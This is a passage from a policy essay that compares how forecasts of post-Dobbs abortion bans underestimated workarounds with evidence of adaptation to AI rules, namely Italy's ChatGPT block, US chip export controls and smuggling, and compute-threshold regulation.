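The number of abortions nationally rose after the ruling, although the forecast was for a fall. Even the first counts, which the Society of Family Planning later revised upward, showed a fall of only about 6%, less than half the minimum the newspaper had forecast.

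The last row is a weak test because Myers supplied both the forecast and the outcome. In an interview that KBIA (2023) published that November, she said that around a fifth of people in ban states were trapped. In June 2025 she told Groch-Begley it was a quarter. She did not explain the calculation in either interview.

### The ban-state total with mailed pills included

The 32% fall leaves out pills that clinicians mailed into ban states, so it may exaggerate how optimistic the forecast of a 21% fall was. These pills can make a large difference. In the second half of 2023, 1,820 Oklahomans traveled to another state for an abortion and 980 got pills under shield laws, according to KGOU (2024). Together, these 2,800 are about 32% below half of the state's 2020 total. Counting only the travelers, the fall is 56%.

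The same calculation can be done for all the ban states together. Figures from Dench and colleagues imply that their residents obtained about 139,000 abortions in 2020, and Grossi gives the later numbers.

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveled to a clinic | | 89,620 | 64,590 |
| Telehealth under shield laws | | 24,460 | 90,460 |
| Total | 139,000 | 114,080 | 155,050 |
| Change since 2020 | | −18% | +12% |
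| Change if 12% of the pills went unused | | −20% | +4% |

The fall in 2023 was therefore close to the 21% that the model predicted, but partly by luck, because the forecast overestimated travel and left out mailed pills, and the two errors nearly canceled. The model implies 79 clinic abortions for every 100 without the bans. For every 100 abortions residents had in 2020, they had about 64 by traveling in 2023 and another 18 by mail. By 2025 they had 46 by traveling and 65 by mail, so the errors no longer canceled.

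The annual figure for 2023 also combines the periods before and after a sharp change in the middle of the year, when clinicians began using shield laws. If travel was steady, residents of ban states made about 44,800 trips in each half. This puts the first half 36% below the 2020 rate, but adding pills mailed under shield laws brings the second half almost exactly back to it. Some of this recovery only reflects Aid Access's switch to US clinicians.

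The two counts don't cover exactly the same states. Myers and colleagues count 15 states that have enforced a total ban for at least a month since the ruling, while Grossi's figures cover 13. The missing two are Wisconsin, where clinics reopened in 2023, and probably Missouri, where voters protected abortion rights in November 2024. Indiana and North Dakota would then have replaced them. Together they have about 4.5 million fewer people than Wisconsin and Missouri, which would lower the 2020 figure by about 6% and make the recovery look stronger. The other available baseline, about 132,000, would also make the recovery look stronger. It comes from combining the 32% fall with the 2023 travel figure.

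The definitions also differ. The 2020 total omits pills from overseas, while the later totals omit abortions that doctors in ban states provided under legal exceptions. The second omission makes little difference, since in 2025 these abortions made up 3% of those that the Society of Family Planning recorded within Indiana, 2% in West Virginia and 1% in Idaho.

Demand has probably grown since 2020, so the 2025 total may still fall short of demand. If demand in the ban states grew by 12% to 20%, as abortions did among residents of other states, the shortfall would be 7% to 14% after allowing for unused pills. There is no direct measure of demand, and the Society of Family Planning cautions that research has yet to capture the underlying need for abortion accurately.

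### Where the national error came from

Taking 14% off the 2020 total of 930,160 gives a forecast of about 800,000 abortions. Clinicians provided 1,126,760 in 2025, about 327,000 more. This is a rough division of the gap:

| Source of the error | Abortions |
|---|---|
| Thirteen bans instead of 22 | +101,000 |
| Fewer trips from ban states than the distance model implies | −45,000 |
| Pills mailed to residents of ban states under shield laws | +90,000 |
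| Growth among residents of other states, at the 2017–2020 rate | +106,000 |
| Further growth among residents of other states | +74,000 |

With the actual bans, the model would have predicted that 21% of 139,000 abortions, or about 29,000, would not take place. That is 3% of the national total instead of 14%. The number of bans therefore explains nearly a third of the error. The 101,000 figure is probably somewhat too high, because six-week limits like Georgia's are counted as no ban and because the 2020 forecast used the steeper Texas curve. With that curve, the thirteen bans would have cut the national total by about 5%.

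Most of the rest of the error comes from people who don't live in ban states. They had about 791,000 abortions in 2020 and 972,000 in 2025, an increase of 181,000. If their abortions had kept growing at the 2017 to 2020 rate, that growth would account for 106,000 of the increase. Travel and mailed pills used by ban-state residents explain much of what happened in those states, but they account for only a net 45,000, or 14%, of the national forecast's error.

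The further growth of 74,000 has several possible causes, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Twenty state Medicaid programs now use state money to cover nearly all medically necessary abortions, according to KFF, and Myers told Groch-Begley that more hospitals had started advertising abortion services. Shield laws may matter more. If clinicians had mailed pills under these laws all year at December 2025's rate of 14,870 a month, about 88,000 packs would have gone to states with restrictions short of a total ban. That is more than 74,000, though many of those patients would otherwise have gone to a clinic.

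Trips from ban states fell short of the model's prediction even in 2023, so the added help for travelers doesn't appear in the table as a positive number. Donations may have prevented a larger shortfall, but crowding at clinics had the opposite effect. According to Myers and colleagues, for the average woman in the future ban states, the share of clinics in the nearest destination city with no appointment within two weeks rose from 40% in March 2022 to 56% in December. Forecasters could have used the Texas estimates to include crowding from the start, but that would have lowered their national forecast further.

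The division depends on the order of the steps and on an uncertain trend. If abortions outside the ban states would have stopped growing in 2020 without *Dobbs* and the FDA's new rule, the 106,000 should move to the last row.

### What forecasters could have known, and when

In 2019 the most recent national count of abortions was for 2017, and it continued a long decline. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that the number would later grow or that a legal service would mail pills. But overseas pills were already on sale, and a forecaster could have shown how the result would change if some fraction of the people who couldn't reach a clinic ordered them. The number of bans was also uncertain, and the 2019 study handled that properly by publishing a version with only eight bans, though its headline used the version with 21.

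The evidence on workarounds improved considerably during 2021, with the FDA's decisions on mailed pills, the telehealth simulation by Thompson and colleagues, and the response to Texas's six-week ban. But forecasters still used long lists of likely bans. The Guttmacher Institute's *If Roe v. Wade Falls*, an interactive map of driving distances, assumed bans in 26 states, though users could compare a total ban with limits at 15 and 20 weeks.

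By the time of the ruling, thirteen states had trigger bans, and Guttmacher had just published its 2020 count, which showed abortions rising. A forecast that assumed thirteen bans and continued growth at the recent rate would have cut the error of 327,000 by about 207,000, or nearly two thirds, without anticipating any workarounds. The remaining 120,000 depended largely on telehealth, for which demand data were scarce, and on shield laws for mailed pills, which did not yet exist. A careful forecaster could have raised the possibility of such a law, as the legal scholars nearly did, but could hardly have estimated that it would lead to 90,000 abortions a year.

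### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas (1976), an economist at the University of Chicago, described the general problem with these models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. A typical model predicts an outcome y from conditions x and a set of fixed coefficients θ:

y = F(x, θ)

To predict the effect of a new policy, the analyst changes x and keeps θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarizes the decisions people made under the old policy. If they decide differently under the new one, θ changes, so it should be written θ(λ), where λ is the policy. His best-known example was inflation. In the past, higher inflation had gone along with lower unemployment. But if a government kept inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect it and raise wages accordingly, and the old relationship would no longer hold.

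In Myers's model, x is the driving distance, and the relevant part of θ is the two coefficients on it, −0.275 and 0.046. They describe how people responded between 2009 and 2019 when clinics closed but abortion stayed legal in their state. Most of the trips were probably within one state, since Myers got very similar results from counties whose nearest clinic was always in their own state. Her results also resembled earlier results for Texas and Wisconsin. This was good evidence that the response was stable from place to place, but all of the evidence came from the same kind of policy.

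The coefficients depend on patients' money as well as their willingness to drive. About 70% of abortion patients have low incomes, and researchers who matched patients to credit records found that 84% had subprime scores, as Myers and colleagues report. A woman who can't borrow $600 and take two days off work may be unable to make a 200-mile trip she badly wants to make. If a fund pays for the trip, or a clinician mails her pills for $150, her response to the same distance changes.

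Births show how far the coefficients moved. Myers's 2021 equation for births is f(d) = 0.027d − 0.004d². It gives 0.0125 at 50 miles and 0.045 at 300, so it predicts 3.3% more births when the drive grows from 50 miles to 300. With the coefficients that Myers and colleagues estimated after *Dobbs* in the March 2025 version of their paper, the same change raises births by 1.8%. The effect of distance had fallen by nearly half. But they also found that a ban raised births by 1.0% even where the drive stayed the same, and the earlier model had no such term. The total, 2.8%, is therefore closer to the prediction than either of its parts would suggest. (The revised version lowers the total to 2.1% to 2.2%.)

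The Lucas critique doesn't account for all the errors. The number of bans is part of x, and the growth in other states would appear in the model's year effect, which a forecast of the bans' effect holds constant. The FDA's decision probably changed the coefficients, but it wasn't a response to *Dobbs*. Even the changes that the ruling did cause differ from Lucas's example, in which the decision-makers themselves adapt. After *Dobbs*, donors, clinicians and legislators changed what patients could choose, and the distance models have no equations for those groups.

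### The case for the forecasters

The forecasters can reply that they never predicted the national count. The New York Times reported that without *Roe* the number of abortions "would be at least 14 percent lower," which compares a country without *Roe* to the same country with it, so growth for unrelated reasons doesn't contradict it. The 22 bans were an assumption of Myers's model, not a prediction. These two points cover the same 207,000 abortions that a better-informed forecaster could have accounted for in June 2022.

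*Predicted changes in abortion access and incidence in a post-Roe world*, the 2019 study, is even easier to defend, because it was a good forecast on its own terms. It covered only the first year and, as the Guttmacher Institute noted at the time, only abortions at health care facilities. Clinicians didn't start mailing pills under shield laws until that first year was over. The study predicted a fall of 32.8% where drives got longer, and travel in the first half of 2023 was 36% below the 2020 rate of resident abortions.

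The defense is weaker for later years, because an exclusion for self-managed abortion doesn't cover pills from US clinicians. The newspaper also gave no time limit. Someone planning clinic capacity or a fund's budget needed to know how many patients to expect. A conditional forecast can help with that only if it includes several scenarios and some idea of how likely each is.

### How forecasts of other rules have fared

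In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson similarly compared cost forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. But forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. The totals were wrong mainly because the rules had less effect than expected. Analysts had misjudged what would have happened without the rules, and some firms had not complied.

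The *Dobbs* forecasts went wrong in much the same way. The distance model predicted fairly well how many people would still reach a clinic after a given increase in distance, but the national figure assumed too many bans, and readers compared it with a total that was already growing. Harrington and colleagues also found that unexpected innovation made some rules cheaper, particularly those that used economic incentives and let firms choose how to comply. Mailed pills similarly made abortion easier for patients to obtain.

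Later reviews found less clear evidence of a consistent bias. The US Office of Management and Budget (2005) examined 47 rules in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* and found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 and underestimated it for 14. Harrington (2006) extended the comparison to 61 rules in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* and found that agencies tended to overestimate both benefits and costs, with no clear bias in the ratio. R. David Simpson (2014) concluded in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that the evidence was too thin to say.

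Overestimating costs also differs somewhat from underestimating workarounds. A factory that finds a cheaper way to cut pollution still achieves what the rule intended, whereas a patient who gets pills by mail defeats the purpose of a ban. Mexico City's driving restrictions are a closer parallel. Since 1989 the city has kept most cars off the road one weekday a week, based on license plate. *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis 2008) found no improvement in air quality, and evidence that people had bought additional cars, many older and dirtier.

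Forecasters can also overestimate how much people will adapt. Sam Peltzman (1975) argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that drivers would respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously, canceling most of the benefit. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* that the laws saved lives and that drivers showed no significant sign of compensating. Myers similarly recalled in the KBIA interview that when the bans began after *Dobbs*, many people expected that everyone who wanted an abortion would find a way to get one. Births rose, which shows that many people did not get one.

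These studies suggest that forecasters often underestimate adaptation, but they don't establish how often. Researchers are more likely to re-examine a rule when its results surprised them, so forecasts that got adaptation about right probably receive less attention.

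## Evidence on how people adapt to rules restricting AI

When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, people started looking for ways around the block on the first working day. US controls on AI chips have been harder to get around, though smugglers may have supplied about a third of the AI computing power in China by the end of 2025. Other rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Many of the strongest models now fall below that threshold, apparently because developers have learned to train them with less computation. Most predictions about these rules lack numbers, so they are harder to score than the abortion forecasts.

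### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on OpenAI's chatbot, effective the next day. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Italian programmers complained online within days, and one programming site warned that the block seriously threatened the competitiveness of the country's developers and businesses. The site gave no number or time frame for this prediction. The same page explained how to get around the block, which would make the predicted harm less likely.

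In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) completed a first test of the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban within three weeks. They used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France in a difference-in-differences design. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a finished version of software fell by half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

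The fall by half was small in absolute terms, about 1.2 percentage points, because only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a given day. Three broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and no measure showed a clear change for users without an affiliation. The paper's abstract nevertheless reported that the "output" of Italian developers had dropped by around 50%.

A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that result. The new analysis had more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and counted many more kinds of work as output. Overall output did not change significantly. About 23% of users produced something on an average day, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4% in that share to a rise of about 9%. The clearest loss was in routine work, where the chance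 that a user closed a reported bug or task fell by about a third.

Programmers with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. This may be because the code it wrote in early 2023 often contained mistakes that beginners struggled to find. A block today would take away a far more useful tool, so the study is a poor guide to what programmers would lose now.

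The evidence on workarounds is the same in both versions. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped by 52 points on April 3, the first working day, on a relative scale from 0 to 100. They averaged 21 points above the expected level over the whole week. Use of one form of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. People clearly reacted at once, but these figures don't show how many got back into ChatGPT, because someone who searches for a VPN may never use one, and the researchers had no daily data on VPN use. Many companies also prohibit such tools on their devices, and programmers could lawfully switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the block did not cover.

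*Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same block, estimated that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterward. It also explains that workarounds make such an estimate too small, because if a share *c* of users keep their access, the average effect across all users is (1 − *c*) times the effect on those who lost it. If a quarter of users had got around the block (an invented figure), a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 11.6% among the rest. The 8.7% is well outside the interval Kreitmeir and Raschky found in 2024, perhaps because the two studies measure output differently. The programming site's warning therefore remains unconfirmed, even for the short run.

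The authority lifted the four-week block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its privacy concerns. The authority had wanted to change OpenAI's conduct, and people who kept using the chatbot during the block did little to prevent that. So unlike an abortion ban, the block could succeed even if many people got around it.

### What people expected from the chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China and told sellers to expect a refusal. It also restricted chip design software, the machines that make advanced chips, and components for those machines.

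Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that month in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that the government intended to keep the performance limit for chips fixed, so "the gap in performance will grow over time." CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* went further, suggesting that losing US chips could put China's entire future as an AI superpower "in jeopardy." More than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centers were American designs.

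Allen was unusually specific about how the policy could fail. He warned that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy chips and smuggle them home, that shell companies could change faster than the government could blacklist them, and that the agency in charge had too little money. He cited a precedent from 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military research center, which kept building supercomputers with them anyway. He also noted that Chinese companies had been stockpiling chipmaking machines before the rules arrived.

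He therefore named the main workarounds but did not estimate their size. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quantified smuggling, but only for a hypothetical large-scale attempt by people linked to China. It described smuggling at the time as limited and possibly about to grow.

The condition behind Allen's prediction did not hold for long. The US government tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in April 2025, when it required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It has since loosened them. The rules China later faced were therefore somewhat different from those people tried to evaluate in 2022, a problem that also affected the forecasts that assumed 22 or 26 abortion bans.

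### How many chips reached China

The best current estimate of chip smuggling into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of an estimated 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached that figure in two ways. It started with indictments and news reports about chips that had left the lawful supply chain, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then guessed how many of those reached China and how much smuggling went undetected. If half of them arrived and the known cases were a quarter of the total, the estimate would be 300,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 600,000. With a detection rate of 10% it would be 1.5 million, and with 80% it would be under 200,000. This simplified calculation comes close to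 Epoch AI's own range for diverted chips, which suggests that most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe.

Epoch AI also made an estimate from the resale market inside China, multiplying the likely number of dealers by the likely volume each one sold. The median was about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion records. The agreement is encouraging, but some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence.

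The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (CNAS 2025), which is similar to Epoch AI's figure of 169,000 for that year. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

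The volume of chips smuggled to China, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025. Part of the increase followed the April 2025 restriction on the H20. Chinese buyers had lawfully imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of that chip, and losing access to it made smuggled chips more attractive. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July 2025.

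Smuggling may also get more attention than its share of the total justifies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of it from domestic companies and from data centers abroad that Chinese customers use remotely. US rules generally permit this remote use. If Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is right, smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power inside China but less than a quarter of what Chinese companies can use.

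### Signs that the controls bind

Smuggled chips could resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, according to Epoch AI. This suggests the controls have made a difference, since buyers would not pay such a premium if they could easily get enough chips lawfully or make do with domestic ones.

Chinese chips have not filled the gap either, although critics of the controls argued in 2022 that cutting off Nvidia would send its Chinese customers to domestic competitors, which could use the revenue to catch up. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

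Allen expected this. He thought the controls on chipmaking machines would be especially hard to evade because the machines, unlike chips, need spare parts and engineers from their American suppliers.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. It is much less certain how much of that difference US export controls on chips caused, because nobody knows what China's share would have been without them. American companies might have outspent Chinese ones anyway. China also restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025, so its own policy caused some of the shortage.

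### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese developers have not fallen years behind despite having fewer chips. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Ahmed attributed it to export controls, immature Chinese chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

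The gap looks smaller on other measures. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

A 3% gap and a nine-month lag can describe the same difference in performance. If the best American score on a test rises from 90 to 93 in nine months, a Chinese model that has just reached 90 is nine months behind but only about 3% worse. Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as scores approach the top of a test, whether or not the weaker side is catching up.

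Chinese developers adapted partly by using computing power more efficiently. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Scarcity gave DeepSeek a strong reason to economize, but any company would want to cut its training costs, so the controls don't explain the whole improvement. Many of the techniques also work best with large amounts of computing power, which limits how far they can replace chips.

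Distillation also reduces the need for chips, because it draws on work an American company has already done. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own talent, data and computing power from what they derive from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Today's lag doesn't show this, for the reason Lucas gave. The lag depends on what American companies are doing now. If they stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would have less to copy, but they would also have a smaller gap to close.

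Allen's prediction therefore looks reasonable for chips and chip production. The suggestion that losing US chips might endanger China's future in AI looks much too strong for the first four years. Like a distance model, it was based on the assumption that people with less access to the usual supply would not find enough other ways to get what they wanted.

### Rules that depend on training compute

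A compute threshold imposes duties on a developer that uses more than a certain number of arithmetic operations to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act applies extra scrutiny to models above 10²⁵. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10²⁶ figure in a law later that year.

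An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 70 million H100-hours, more than twice what Llama 3.1 405B needed. Training DeepSeek-V3 took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Using such a threshold to pick out the most capable models assumes that those models also took the most computation to train. That seemed safe to assume in early 2025. According to a statement that Willison (2025), a programmer, posted on his blog that March, Anthropic had said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

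Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were still trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He adds that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The earlier statement may still be literally true, because a model can be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stay under the threshold. But a regulator who expected 10²⁶ to cover nearly every leading model by 2026 would have been wrong.

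### Avoiding a threshold or progressing past it

Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. That would be enough to explain these figures, so they don't show that Anthropic kept its models small to escape regulation. If, for illustration, the computation needed for the same result halved each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take a quarter as many in 2026. Developers would want those savings even if no threshold existed.

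If companies were deliberately staying under the threshold, many models should fall just below it, say at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and few just above it. Companies should also have started using more computation once the threshold no longer applied. Outsiders can't check the first prediction because developers rarely publish exact figures. The end of Biden's order is a poor test of the second because California adopted the same threshold within a year.

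How developers respond to a compute threshold also depends on the duties it triggers. A company has little reason to weaken a flagship model to avoid writing a report, but it might do so to avoid a ban or a long delay. Experience with compute thresholds so far is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a strict limit.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number is better. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves at tasks such as coding through trial and feedback.

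Kaplan warned in response that a cap on loss could push developers toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous, and that they could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives figures for four OpenAI models that show how much room a cap would leave:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
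|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. OpenAI built these models before anyone proposed the cap, so they show that a developer could comply with it and still make large gains, but they are not examples of avoidance. Kaplan's warning is more useful to a forecaster than most of the predictions about chips or ChatGPT because it identifies both the workaround and the stage of training where it would appear, though nobody can score it until companies adopt a limit.

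### Five points of comparison with abortion bans

| | Abortion bans | Italy's ChatGPT block | Chip controls | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 139,000 abortions a year before the bans | Everyone in Italy who used ChatGPT | Chinese AI companies and the dealers who supply them | A small number of developers |
| Cost of the workaround | Often $150 or less for pills, far more for a trip | Little money, some time | Up to twice the normal price of a chip | Often negative, since efficiency saves money |
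| Visibility | Trips appear in clinic records, informal pills mostly don't | Visible only as a rise in searches and Tor use | Partly visible in trade data and indictments | Known mainly to the developer |
| Protection elsewhere | Shield laws in eight states | ChatGPT stayed lawful in neighboring countries | Resale is legal in China | Little needed, since staying below is legal |
| Physical bottleneck | Clinics, but much less so pills | None for users | Chips, and the machines that make them | Chips, although the rule counts operations |

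Averages are more useful to forecasters when many people make separate decisions. Myers could estimate the effect of distance because the individual circumstances of thousands of people largely canceled out. By contrast, two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions. One is an indictment of employees at the server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns chips apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The allegations are largely unproven, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. A forecast based on typical dealers would miss operations of that size. Forecasting the use of mailed pills was somewhat similar, because many patients depended on a few organizations whose actions forecasters had to predict.

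Cost affects adaptation differently under each rule. Cheap mailed pills let people who couldn't have paid for a trip get abortions. Chip buyers are companies with large budgets, so if the price doubles, they can still buy chips, but fewer. Developers often save money by staying below a compute threshold, so it is hard to tell whether they are avoiding the rule or just engineering well.

Visible workarounds are easier to count and to stop. Authorities can inspect a data center, and a shipment of servers leaves customs records in two countries, but a package of pills looks like any other mail. Training compute may be the least visible, judging by Kaplan's statement that outsiders usually overestimate it. A regulator that relies on a compute threshold therefore needs accurate reports from developers or inspectors with access to their records.

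Shield laws protect the supplier of abortion pills, whereas China's laws protect the dealer and buyer of chips. A person who diverts chips from an American company can still go to prison in the United States. This is probably one reason the chip controls have held up better than the abortion bans did once clinicians could mail pills. Renting chips in a foreign data center is closer to traveling for an abortion, because the customer uses the internet to reach a service in a place where it is lawful.

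How much people adapt to a restriction seems to depend most on whether supply can bypass the point it controls. Clinics stopped being a bottleneck for abortion once pills could travel by mail, because pills are light and many suppliers can send them. Advanced chips are small enough to smuggle, but a few companies design nearly all of them, and those companies rely on machines that are even harder to replace. A forecaster who considered this in 2022 would have expected people to adapt more to the abortion bans than to the chip controls, and more to the controls on finished chips than to those on machines.

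### Where the comparison fails

Under an abortion ban, a pregnant woman has only weeks to find a workaround, and a delay can leave her without one, whereas an AI company facing chip controls can wait for a shipment or a better algorithm. But the US government wanted to stay ahead of China, so it can count even a nine-month delay as a partial success. A chip control can therefore work without stopping anything permanently, which is mostly not true of an abortion ban.

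Evasion also affects AI rules differently from abortion bans, because AI models can be copied. If a ban stops one in five people from getting an abortion, it has that effect whatever the other four do. But if controls prevent four out of five companies from training a powerful model and the fifth publishes its own for anyone to download, the other four can use it too. The number of people who get around an AI rule may therefore matter less than whether the most capable one does.

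Italy's block is also a weak comparison because it lasted four weeks, and most of the organized response to the abortion bans took months to develop. The Italian data can show how quickly individuals react to a block, but not what new businesses or friendly governments would have done if it had stayed in place.

AI rules also have no good equivalent of birth records. The closest is a model's capability, which reflects gains from smuggled chips, rented chips and better algorithms. But researchers can test only the models that companies make available, and no statistical office records the models that were never built for lack of chips.
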